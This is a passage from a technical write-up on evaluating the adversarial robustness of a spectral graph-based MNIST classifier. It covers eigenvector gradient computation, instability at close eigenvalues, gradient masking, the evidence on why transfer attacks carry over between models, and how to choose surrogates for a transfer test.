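The classifier also uses only 20 of the 11,000 eigenvectors. The Lanczos method finds a few eigenvectors at the end of the spectrum by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each product takes n² multiplications, or 121 million here, so a few hundred products take far less work than a full decomposition. *Modified CNN-Learned Surrogate Covariance With Krylov/Lanczos Subspace for DoA Estimation* (Brandt, Rangel de Sousa and Brusamarello, 2026) compares the two methods on a task that uses eigenvectors to locate the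 sources of radio signals. For a complex matrix of dimension 2,048, a full decomposition took about 15.7 seconds and 12 Lanczos steps took about 0.06 seconds, with practically identical results. The task needed only three eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues were well separated from the rest, and finding 20 eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalue gaps would take more steps.

Lanczos alone does not give the gradient, because the sum for $u_k$ runs over all the eigenvectors. The adjoint method gets around this. Xie, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Automatic differentiation of dominant eigensolver and its applications in quantum physics*, derive $u_k$ from a linear system instead. Multiplying the sum for $u_k$ by $\lambda_k I - L$, where I is the identity matrix, cancels every denominator and leaves

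$$(\lambda_k I - L)\,u_k = g_k - v_k\,(v_k^T g_k), \qquad v_k^T u_k = 0$$

The only eigenvector in these equations is $v_k$. The second equation determines the part of $u_k$ along $v_k$, which the first leaves undetermined. Xie and colleagues show that the solution equals the full sum, so the only error comes from the solver. They used the method on a physics problem of dimension about one million. Their matrix had a structure that made products with it fast to compute, whereas the weighted image graph has an edge between every pair of nodes.

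The choice of solver matters, because a direct solver would have to factorize the matrix again for each of the 20 eigenvalues. Each factorization takes about n³/3 operations, so all 20 would take about 6.7n³, more than the full decomposition they were meant to replace. Measured times also suggest no saving. *Porting the Nonlinear Optimization Library HiOp to Accelerator-Based Hardware Architectures* (2026) reports that one such factorization took 0.81 seconds on a GPU at dimension 16,000, including the time to copy the data. Scaled to 11,000 images, 20 factorizations would take about 5 seconds, roughly as long as one full decomposition.

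An iterative solver needs only products with the matrix. The tester can also make the system easier to solve by directly writing out the terms of the sum that involve the first 21 eigenvectors, since Lanczos has already found those vectors. For the remaining part, $L - \lambda_k I$ has only positive eigenvalues, so the standard conjugate gradient method works.

An H100 can read about 3,430 GB per second from memory, so one pass through the matrix takes about 0.3 milliseconds. If Lanczos and the linear solves together need 300 passes, a PGD step takes under 0.1 seconds, and the separate attack on all 1,000 images takes about an hour instead of 2.3 days. The number of passes is a guess, and small eigengaps would increase it. If the tester stops Lanczos early, the eigenvectors are only approximate, and the formulas above are no longer exact. *Gradients of Functions of Large Matrices* (2024)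 derives gradients through the Lanczos steps themselves for this case.

### When eigenvalues are close

A gradient that takes less computation can still be unreliable. The derivative of $v_k$ divides by $\lambda_k - \lambda_m$, so it grows without limit as the two eigenvalues approach each other. Garg and his co-authors implemented their neural network in PyTorch, a software library whose documentation warns that eigenvector gradients are finite only if all eigenvalues are distinct, and are unstable if any two are close. The warning covers even pairs of eigenvalues that the classifier never uses, whereas in the adjoint method only gaps next to the 20 selected eigenvalues matter.

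Large matrices are more likely to have close eigenvalues. Wang, Dang and colleagues (*Robust Differentiable SVD*, 2021) generated 10,000 random covariance matrices of each size they tested. At dimension 150, more than 0.1% of them had two eigenvalues within about 0.001 of each other. The scaled Laplacian of the MNIST graph has 11,000 eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the average gap is below 0.0002, although the gaps among the smallest eigenvalues may be much larger.

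Close eigenvalues can ruin the training of a neural network. In the same paper, an image classifier with an eigenvector layer failed to train in more than half of 18 attempts when the matrix had dimension 4, and in every attempt at larger sizes. One of Brandt and colleagues' networks collapsed partway through training, when its error jumped from about 2.5 to 35 degrees. An otherwise identical network that used Lanczos did not collapse, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

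An attack is less fragile than training. PGD ignores the size of the gradient, so a huge gradient produces a step of the same size as a tiny one, provided that the numbers do not overflow. The more serious problem is that the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & t \\ t & 0.001 \end{pmatrix}$$

At t = 0 its eigenvalues are 0.001 apart, and its eigenvectors turn at a rate of 1,000 per unit of t. At that rate, an eigenvector of length 1 would move by 10 by t = 0.01, which is impossible. It actually turns by about 44 degrees and moves by 0.74. A PGD step of ordinary size could overshoot in the same way, so the tester may need smaller steps and more restarts.

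The eigengap also appears in the robustness bound of Theorem 1, whose denominator is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the stricter graph. A large gap makes the gradient reliable and helps keep the features stable. When the gap is small, the gradient is hard to use, the bound is weak, and small changes to the images may move the features a long way. Whether the labels change too depends on the linear classifier. A tester who gives up on the gradient because the eigenvalues are close therefore has no reason to assume that the model is robust.

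Researchers have developed gradients that stay finite when eigenvalues are close. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *Backpropagation-Friendly Eigendecomposition*, compute the eigenvectors exactly but replace the troublesome fraction in the gradient with the first K terms of a series:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{K-1}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i}$$

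They used K = 19. The 2021 paper evaluates the same kind of series directly, which avoids the rounding errors that built up in the earlier iterative procedure.

Both methods were designed for the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, whereas the spectral classifier uses the smallest. A tester could apply them to 2I − L, which has the same eigenvectors as the scaled Laplacian L but reverses the order of the eigenvalues, though the approximation is then poor. Laplacian eigenvalues of 0.10 and 0.11 become 1.90 and 1.89, so r is about 0.995, and 19 terms give only about 10% of the true fraction. Reaching 95% would take about 600 terms. For eigenvalues of 0.10 and 0.20, 19 terms give 64%. The stabilized gradient thus gives too little weight to the directions in which the features move most easily, and an attack that uses it could make the model look more robust than it is.

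If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, their eigenvectors are not unique, since any rotation of the two is equally valid. *Learning the exchange-correlation functional from nature with fully differentiable density functional theory* (2021) drops the terms with a zero denominator. This is correct only if the loss is the same for every such rotation. A linear classifier with fixed weights does not meet that condition, because rotating two of its features generally changes its scores.

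### Signs and order

Even when all the eigenvalues are well separated, a solver may return either $v_k$ or $-v_k$. The derivative is correct for both, but the solver can switch between them from one PGD step to the next. The classifier's scores then jump for reasons unrelated to the attack. With 20 eigenvectors, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, sign combinations.

Fixing the signs takes almost no computation. At every step, a tester can apply the sign rule that Garg and colleagues use for new images, which takes one inner product per eigenvector.

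Two eigenvalues can also change places during an attack, so that one feature takes on the values of another. Garg and his co-authors describe a version of the features for new images that avoids this too. It adds a zero for the new image to each of the training graph's eigenvectors, then projects them onto the space spanned by the new graph's first k eigenvectors. The result depends only on that space, so the signs, order and rotations of the eigenvectors within it make no difference. Its gradient is unstable only if the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues are close. But the MNIST models appear to use the eigenvectors themselves, so testing the projected version would mean testing a different classifier.

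The developer could instead refit the linear classifier each time the graph changes. The signs and order of the eigenvectors would then no longer matter, but the altered images would affect the classifier's weights as well as its features, and a complete gradient would have to include the effect on the weights. The extra computation would be small because the classifier has only 210 parameters (20 weights and one constant for each of the ten digits).

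### The thresholded graph

The main problem with the unweighted model is that each edge weight jumps from 1 to 0 at distance 9, so its derivative with respect to the pixels is zero everywhere except at that distance, where it does not exist. PGD therefore gets a gradient of 784 zeros and never leaves its starting point, even if the eigenvectors are computed faster.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. An attacker can still add or remove edges by moving an image across the threshold. If PGD failed on this model, we could not conclude anything about its robustness.

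A tester can still compute the derivative of the loss with respect to an edge weight, $\partial \ell / \partial a_{ij}$, which indicates the edges an attacker would gain most from adding or removing. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε who moves one image can change only those of its edges whose length is within ε of 9. To guide the search, a tester can replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve that falls from 1 to 0 around distance 9, compute gradients through the curve, and check the resulting images on the real model. Each gradient then takes about as much computation as in the weighted model. But if the thresholded graph splits into several pieces, the eigenvalue zero repeats, and its eigenvectors are no longer unique.

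A direct attack on the weighted model was therefore feasible, at least with all the test images in one graph, and the adjoint method now makes separate attacks feasible too. Close eigenvalues make such an attack harder to tune but do not rule it out. On the unweighted model, a direct attack needs a substitute for the threshold before it can use gradients.

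## Why adversarial examples made on one model fool another

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. It works when a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's, but this is not guaranteed. An example with two small linear models shows how the attack can fail.

### A linear example

Each model's score is a weighted sum of four inputs, and a positive score gives the correct label. The surrogate's weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the target's are (1, 1, 1, −0.5). The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

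The best attack on the surrogate lowers all four inputs by 0.1. The same change lowers the target's score by

$$0.1 \times (1 + 1 + 1 - 0.5) = 0.25$$

The target's fourth weight is negative, so lowering the fourth input raises the score by 0.05 and partly offsets the attack. An attack computed directly on the target would raise that input instead, lowering the score by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 in total.

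Suppose the target gives an input a score of 0.3. The transfer attack reduces the score to 0.05, which leaves the label correct, while the direct attack reduces it to −0.05 and changes the label. The same happens to every input with a score between 0.25 and 0.35. A transfer test counts all these inputs as correctly classified, so it overstates robust accuracy by their share of the test set.

The gap can be much larger. If the target's weights were (1, 1, −1, −1), the transferred change would not affect the score, but a direct attack would lower it by 0.4.

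### Aligned gradients and smooth surrogates

For models that are not linear, the gradient plays the part of the weights over short distances. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to predict how much of an attack carries over. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best small change on the surrogate has length ε and points along ĝ. It raises the target's loss by about

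$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^T g}{\|\hat g\|} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that carries over. In the linear example the cosine is 0.69. (The fraction there was slightly higher, 0.25/0.35 = 0.71, because the budget limited each input separately.)

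A transfer test cannot show whether a target is hard to attack because its gradient is small or because its gradient points away from the surrogate's. A small gradient makes direct attacks harder too, while a difference in direction hinders only the transfer attack.

The surrogate's training also affects transfer. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same data changes its loss a lot, PGD may find a maximum that no other model shares. Regularization penalizes complicated solutions during training, which tends to make the loss smoother, so Demontis and colleagues expected strongly regularized models to make better surrogates.

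They tested this on MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test images with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 5. The models included logistic regression, small neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (SVMs), which place the class boundary as far as possible from the training images on either side. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each type.

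At a budget of 1, the cosine had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of transfer error to direct error across the pairs of models. Smooth surrogates also did better, sometimes by a wide margin. At a budget of 2, attacks made on a strongly regularized linear SVM raised the error of a weakly regularized one to 80%. Attacks made on a surrogate with the target's own settings raised it to only 27%, so copying the target's design would have been a poor strategy here. The smooth surrogate's attacks still raised the error to 72% when it had only a fifth of the training data.

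An attack made on a smooth surrogate can work better than one made directly on the target. In separate experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, Demontis and her co-authors found that the transferred attack did more damage for some pairs of surrogate and target. They note that earlier work had found the same with ordinary adversarial examples. A direct search can get stuck when the target's loss is irregular, and a smoother surrogate may lead to a better solution. This is relevant to the spectral classifier, whose gradient becomes unreliable when eigenvalues are close.

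*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still lists model complexity and alignment with the models' weights as the factors researchers have linked to transfer.

### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

The cosine concerns one direction per image. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many independent directions fool a model. They reasoned that two models are more likely to share some of these directions if each model has many.

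Tramèr and colleagues start from the gradient g. If an attacker needs only a fraction α of the largest rise in loss that the budget allows, any unit vector r with gᵀr ≥ α‖g‖ is good enough. For k perpendicular vectors of this kind, the sum of the squares (gᵀr)² is at most ‖g‖² by Pythagoras' theorem. Each square is at least α²‖g‖², so k can be at most 1/α². They show that an attacker can always reach this limit, rounded down, as long as it does not exceed the number of pixels. If a fifth of the largest rise is enough, 25 perpendicular directions work, at least while the loss stays close to linear.

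On two fully connected MNIST networks with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the method found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. On two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and on average only 2.24 of these also fooled the target. The often-quoted figure of 25 comes from one pair of networks at one budget.

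Tramèr and his co-authors also measured how far apart different models' boundaries are. Starting from a test image, they moved in a fixed direction in steps of 0.05 until each model changed its label. In the adversarial direction, an undefended network changed its label after an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64, and a second undefended network did so within 0.32 of that point. If the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A change of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries in either case. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in harmless directions, such as the direction towards the nearest image of another class. When the surrogate was a linear SVM, however, its boundary lay much further from the others in adversarial directions.

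A budget of 5 is very large for MNIST, however. It can move more than half of the images more than halfway to an image of another digit, so some of the transfer at that budget may come from images that have started to change digit. The measured gaps are better evidence about smaller budgets, and they suggest that transfer becomes unreliable when the budget is only just large enough to reach the surrogate's boundary.

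### Fragile features in the data

Neighbouring boundaries and aligned gradients describe transfer, but they do not explain why separately trained models are so similar. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data. They argue that standard datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. People do not notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

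In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled them with the wrong classes it had predicted, and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do predict the class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these findings, concludes that they explain transfer between models with different architectures and training sets. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) draws the same conclusion, though it describes the reasons for transfer as unknown overall.

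Tramèr and colleagues showed how an attacker can make adversarial examples from the data alone, without a surrogate model. They computed the average images of MNIST 3s and 7s, then shifted every test image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class average to the other. People could still recognize the digits. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model (which also uses products of pixels), and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

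They also proved a theorem about models that compute features from the image and then apply a linear classifier to them. Such a shift must transfer to one of these models if, when measured in the model's features, it still points mostly from one class average to the other. The convolutional network did not meet this condition. The spectral classifier also applies a linear classifier to features, so a tester could check the condition on its 20 features.

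*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. If this interference is the main cause, there is less reason to expect transfer to the spectral classifier, which has no hidden units. The non-robust-features account, by contrast, predicts transfer to any model that relies on the same fragile patterns.

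### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and his co-authors used the same 3s and 7s to build a counterexample to the general rule that if two models are accurate but fragile, adversarial examples made on one will fool the other. On the original images, examples crafted with an ℓ2 budget of 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time.

They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them values with opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two values now gives the label perfectly, but neither pixel alone helps predict it. The quadratic model can compute the product, but the linear model cannot.

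Both models remained fragile, but to different attacks. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, while altering the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither attack worked on the other model, and an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

The images are artificial, since real pixels have no negative values, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset behaves like this. The example still disproves the general rule. If a target depends on a relationship that the surrogate cannot represent, no amount of optimization on the surrogate will find the resulting weakness.

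### Transfer between different types of model

Garg and colleagues justified their transfer attack by citing Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), *Transferability in Machine Learning*, as evidence that such attacks can fool many different models. That paper compared five types of classifier on MNIST: a convolutional neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. A sixth classifier used the majority vote of the other five.

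Papernot and colleagues first measured transfer between models of the same type. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 images and made 10,000 adversarial examples on each model. For the models they attacked with the fast gradient sign method, they used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Over 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between neural networks. Transfer was weaker for the SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

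To test transfer between model types, they trained one model of each type on 50,000 images and tried every pairing. They lowered the gradient-sign budget to 0.25 and adjusted the SVM attack so that its changes were about the same size.

| Target | Share of transferred examples it misclassified |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47% to 89%, depending on the surrogate |
| Linear SVM | 91% of those from logistic regression |
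| Majority vote of five models | up to 44% |
| Neural network | 0.8% to 38%, depending on the surrogate |

The ranges for the decision tree and the neural network include examples from a surrogate of the same type. The lowest rates may also be partly due to weaker attacks, because the changes made using the decision tree were on average less than a tenth as large as the others.

Papernot and his co-authors describe the nearest-neighbour classifier and the neural network as resilient to adversarial examples made on other types of model. This weakens the case for using transfer on the spectral classifier, because the nearest-neighbour classifier is the only one of their targets that also works by comparing images. Their SVM was linear, so they did not test a kernel classifier, which would score an image by its similarity to the training images. They also did not use an adversarially trained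 surrogate.

They suggest that the nearest-neighbour classifier and the decision tree may owe some of their robustness to being non-differentiable. That can't fully explain it, because the decision tree was the easiest target for examples from other types of model. Demontis and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many trees, were also the easiest target. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, transferred examples raised the forests' error to around 50%, no better than guessing between two digits, while no other target's error exceeded 28%. A tree's sharp thresholds block the attacker's gradient, but an image can still cross one by accident. For example, one of the trees labelled an image as an 8 if a particular pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

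In their 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using surrogates trained on the labels each service returned for 800 queries. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of the resulting examples and the Google one 89%. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, the model type most vulnerable to examples made on another model of the same type. Google had not disclosed its method. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work on an unusual target.

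When the same technique was used to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier, neural networks trained on the classifier's answers agreed with it on 82% to 86% of test images. But two models can agree on ordinary images even if their gradients point in different directions, and attacks depend on the gradients.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested a much larger set of pairs. They trained 60 neural networks to tell manipulated images of faces from authentic ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two pretraining tasks and five training sets. Pairing each network as a surrogate with every other network as a target gave 3,540 pairs. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 manipulated images within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), then counted how often a target that had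 caught an image before the alteration accepted it as authentic afterward.

AutoAttack runs several standard attacks in turn, while CW–EOT searches for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. When run directly on a detector, the two attacks had average success rates of 99.8% and 99.96%. When examples made on one detector were tried on others, the averages fell to 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT.

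The averages hide large differences between pairs. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared one characteristic with otherwise similar pairs that did not. The table lists how many percentage points higher the success rate was for pairs that shared each characteristic.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining task | 9.4 | 21.3 |
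| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The attacks seem to exploit different similarities between models, so the transfer rate between two models depends on the attack. Shared data matters under CW–EOT, which fits the account of Ilyas et al., but shared design matters under AutoAttack, which is harder to explain by the data alone.

The study also tested whether low transfer means that a target is robust. For each image, Mamede and his co-authors checked whether any example from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. They left out surrogates with the target's design and those whose training data contained all of the target's manipulated images. The average success rate across both attacks still rose to 64.5%, and it reached 96.4% when they allowed every surrogate except the target. These rates are upper limits because they assume the attacker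 knows which example to pick, but they show how much testing with a single surrogate can underestimate a target's weakness.

All 60 models were neural networks, and each configuration was trained only once. The study gives a reason to distrust a low transfer rate when the target is not a neural network, but no estimate of how low that rate is likely to be.

### A small network against the spectral classifier

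The surrogate and target of Garg and colleagues share little besides their training data. In the closest published comparisons, which involve two other distance-based classifiers, the nearest-neighbour classifier of Papernot and colleagues resisted transfer, but the kernel SVM of Demontis and colleagues did not. Examples from a strongly regularized network with two hidden layers of 50 units raised the error of a weakly regularized kernel SVM from 1% to 52% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while a direct attack raised it to 81%. The average cosine between the two models' gradients was 0.67.

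The difference may come from how quickly each classifier discounts distant images. The SVM uses weights of exp(−0.01 d²), where d is the distance to a training image. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the closest image, but Papernot and his co-authors crafted examples using a smoothed version of it with weights of exp(−d²). All three models in the table worked on MNIST pixels between 0 and 1.

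| Classifier | Weight at distance d | Weight at distance 6 relative to distance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM | exp(−0.01 d²) | 1.6 times |
| Weighted spectral classifier | exp(−0.1 d²) | 90 times |
| Smoothed nearest neighbour | exp(−d²) | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ times |

The kernel SVM averages over a large part of the training set, which makes its score smooth, while the smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier depends almost entirely on the closest image. The spectral classifier falls between them, so we can't tell from either result what to expect from it.

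The eigenvector equation gives a more detailed prediction. Write $D_i$ for the degree of image i. For the scaled Laplacian,

$$(1 - \lambda_k)\,v_k(i) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_i D_j}}\,v_k(j)$$

Each feature of an image is thus a weighted sum of the same feature in its neighbours. If an attacker adds a change δ to image i, each of its edge weights becomes

$$a_{ij}' = a_{ij}\; e^{-0.1\|\delta\|^2}\; e^{\,0.2\,\delta^T (x_j - x_i)}$$

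The middle factor is the same for every neighbour. If the other images' features stay fixed, it shrinks all 20 features of image i by the same proportion, about 5% for a change of length 1, which will rarely change the label. Only the last factor strengthens some neighbours relative to others, and it depends on how far δ points towards each one.

A large part of a transferred change may therefore be wasted. For example, if a pixel is black in the attacked image and in every training image, brightening it doesn't change the last factor, though the surrogate network may respond strongly. But a change that makes a 3 more like a typical 7 should affect both models. If the average 3 and the average 7 are 5 apart, shifting a 3 by 1 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7 typically makes its edges to 7s about 2.7 times heavier relative to its edges to 3s.

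The non-robust-features account also suggests that transfer from an ordinary network would be weak. The target's eigenvectors depend only on distances, so a faint pattern gets no extra weight for predicting the label. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, which should make the surrogate more like the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, across 36 image models, examples from adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than examples from ordinary ones. This offers some support for using such a surrogate, although the targets in that study were all neural networks.

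A surrogate of either kind could miss weaknesses that exist only in the target, like the centre pixels in the artificial 3s and 7s. For example, an image might have a few close neighbours of the wrong digit, and a small move towards them could change its features substantially. The surrogate network does not store the training images, so its gradient won't necessarily point towards those neighbours. In the unweighted model, the critical neighbours are those at a distance of almost exactly 9. Transferred changes will move some of them across the threshold by accident, as happened with the random forests. But a spectral feature depends on many edges, so one such crossing is less likely to change it than to change a decision tree's output.

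For the weighted model, a tester can measure the cosine between the two gradients directly instead of relying on these predictions. If each test image is in its own graph, this takes one eigenvector computation per image, or about 80 minutes for 1,000 images on an H100. A 40-step direct attack would take 2.3 days. If the average cosine is low, the transfer test was too weak to provide much evidence about robustness. A high average would be more reassuring, but only for changes small enough that neither gradient changes direction much along the way.

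## Choosing a surrogate and crafting the examples

A transfer test runs in this order:

1. Fix the perturbation budget and the test images.
2. Choose one or more surrogates.
3. Craft examples on each surrogate.
4. Check that the examples fool the surrogate.
5. Give the examples to the target unchanged.
6. Record the result for every image.

Most published research concerns steps 2 and 3, and nearly all of it uses neural networks as targets. Someone testing the spectral classifier can use the same methods but may not get the same success rates.

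### The budget and the test images

In a 10,000-image MNIST sample, the closest two images of different digits are 3.03 apart in ℓ2, so a budget of 1.5, just under half that distance, is a sensible upper limit for the main test. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, up to one at which every attack succeeds. If accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack is probably faulty.

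At large budgets, the spectral classifier may mislabel an image because the change distorts it, rather than because the surrogate and the target share a weakness. Random noise points towards no particular neighbour, so it increases an image's distance from all of them. In the weighted model, noise of length 1 shrinks the image's features by about 5%, and noise of length 5 shrinks them by about 71%. The linear classifier adds a constant to each digit's score, and when the features are that small, the constants may decide the label. In the unweighted model, noise of length 5 removes the edges to all neighbours more than about 7.5 away. To check whether distortion is the cause, the tester can add random noise of the same length as the crafted changes to the same images. If the noise causes nearly as many errors as the crafted changes, distortion explains most of the errors those changes cause.

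The test images should be ones that the target and all the surrogates label correctly before the attack. Otherwise the target's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. The tester then has to distinguish the attack's success rate from the target's measured adversarial accuracy. If the target labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack fools it on 95 of those, the success rate is 10% (95 of 950) and the measured adversarial accuracy is 85.5% (855 of 1,000).

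The target should also process the images as it would in use. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that many earlier evaluations skipped the resizing and cropping that image classifiers normally apply. In one of their tests, restoring these steps raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%. For the spectral classifier, the tester has to decide whether to add each altered image to a clean graph on its own. Wang, Ge and colleagues advise saving the examples as ordinary image files before testing them. Saving rounds each pixel value to a multiple of 1/255, a change of at most 0.002, so the tester should check again that the examples are within the budget.

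### Which network to train

Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with a model as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. For many defences, that is the same network without the defence. The spectral classifier has no undefended version, and the most similar ordinary model is probably a kernel classifier that compares an image with the training images using the same weights, exp(−0.1 d²). The kernel classifier handles each image separately, so its gradient takes little computation.

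Among neural networks, shallow ones seem to make better surrogates. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained four MNIST networks with hidden layers of 500 units. They attacked each with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16 and tested the examples on the other three.

| Hidden layers in the surrogate | Average success rate on the other networks |
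|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 8 | 30% |

The first row is doubtful. A network without hidden layers is linear, and linear models usually reach about 92% accuracy on MNIST, whereas the paper reports over 98% for all its networks. The other rows still support using a shallow surrogate like the one Garg and colleagues used.

Wu and colleagues found that the best surrogates for attacks on photograph classifiers combined high accuracy with few parameters. They also found that examples can transfer between two networks much better in one direction than in the other. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but examples made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain how well examples transfer.

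The evidence on adversarially trained surrogates is mixed. Li and colleagues made examples on a ResNet-50 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and measured the average accuracy of nine other networks on them. With simple repeated gradient steps, average accuracy was 87.8% on examples from an ordinary surrogate and 47.5% on examples from an adversarially trained one. But with a stronger attack that combined several of the methods described below, the ordinary surrogate did better, lowering accuracy to 35.7%, compared with 43.0% for the adversarially trained one. Training several small MNIST networks takes little time, so a tester can use both kinds.

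A third option is a network made slightly robust by adversarial training with a small perturbation budget. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) studied targeted attacks and found that slightly robust networks made the most transferable examples. These carried over even to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. But more robust surrogates worked better when the target was also adversarially trained. The spectral classifier's robustness is unknown, so a tester could train surrogates at several ℓ2 budgets, such as 0, 0.5 and 1.5.

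The tester can also attack several surrogates at once. In the ensemble attack that Yanpei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016, the attacker averages the probabilities from Q models and raises the loss of the average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\left(\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} f_q(x + \delta),\; y\right)$$

Crafting examples on an ensemble of surrogates favours weaknesses that the models share, because a change that exploits a quirk of one model has little effect on the others. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, examples made on ResNet-50 alone fooled four transformers 23% of the time on average, while examples made on an ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled them 54% of the time. An ensemble for the spectral classifier could combine an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and the kernel classifier.

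### Learning from the target's outputs

An attacker can also train a surrogate to imitate the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes the standard procedure. The attacker collects a small set of images, gets the target's label for each, and trains the surrogate on these labels. The attacker then copies every image, moves each copy a fixed step in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, and gets the target's labels for the copies. After several rounds of training and copying, the set shows more accurately where the target's labels change. In an example from *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), the attacker starts with ten images of each digit, which need not resemble the target's training data.

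*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute has to be differentiable. Transfer attacks can therefore be used on the unweighted spectral model, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The number of queries grows quickly, because the set doubles in each round. Starting with n images, ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used this attack on several defences, with 150 starting images and six rounds, which by this formula is 9,600 queries. If every query to the spectral classifier needs its own five-second eigenvector computation, labelling takes about 13 hours. Papernot and colleagues reduced the number by letting the set double for only the first σ rounds and then adding κ randomly chosen images per round:

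$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho - \sigma)$$

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same six rounds would take 2,400 queries, or a little over three hours.

An outside attacker may see only labels, but a tester with full access can choose which of the target's outputs the substitute learns to predict. Labels are the least informative choice, because an accurate target's labels nearly always match the true ones on ordinary images, and a substitute trained on them would hardly differ from a surrogate trained on the true labels. The linear classifier's ten scores are more useful because they also show how close an image is to being given a different label.

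The tester could go further and train the substitute to predict the 20 spectral features, then apply the target's own linear classifier to the predictions. The eigenvectors already contain the features of all 11,000 images, so the first training set requires no new computation. But accurate predictions on clean images do not guarantee an accurate gradient. The training set also needs altered images, with features computed from new graphs and with consistent signs. An error matters most in a feature to which the linear classifier gives large weights, so the training loss should penalize it more heavily there. Before using the substitute, the tester can check whether it predicts how the target's scores change on altered images that it has not seen. (A stand-in built from the target's own eigenvectors would need no training.)

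### Making the examples carry over

Simple repeated gradient steps tend to overfit by exploiting details of the surrogate that other models lack. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to reduce this overfitting, most of which rely on a few mechanisms.

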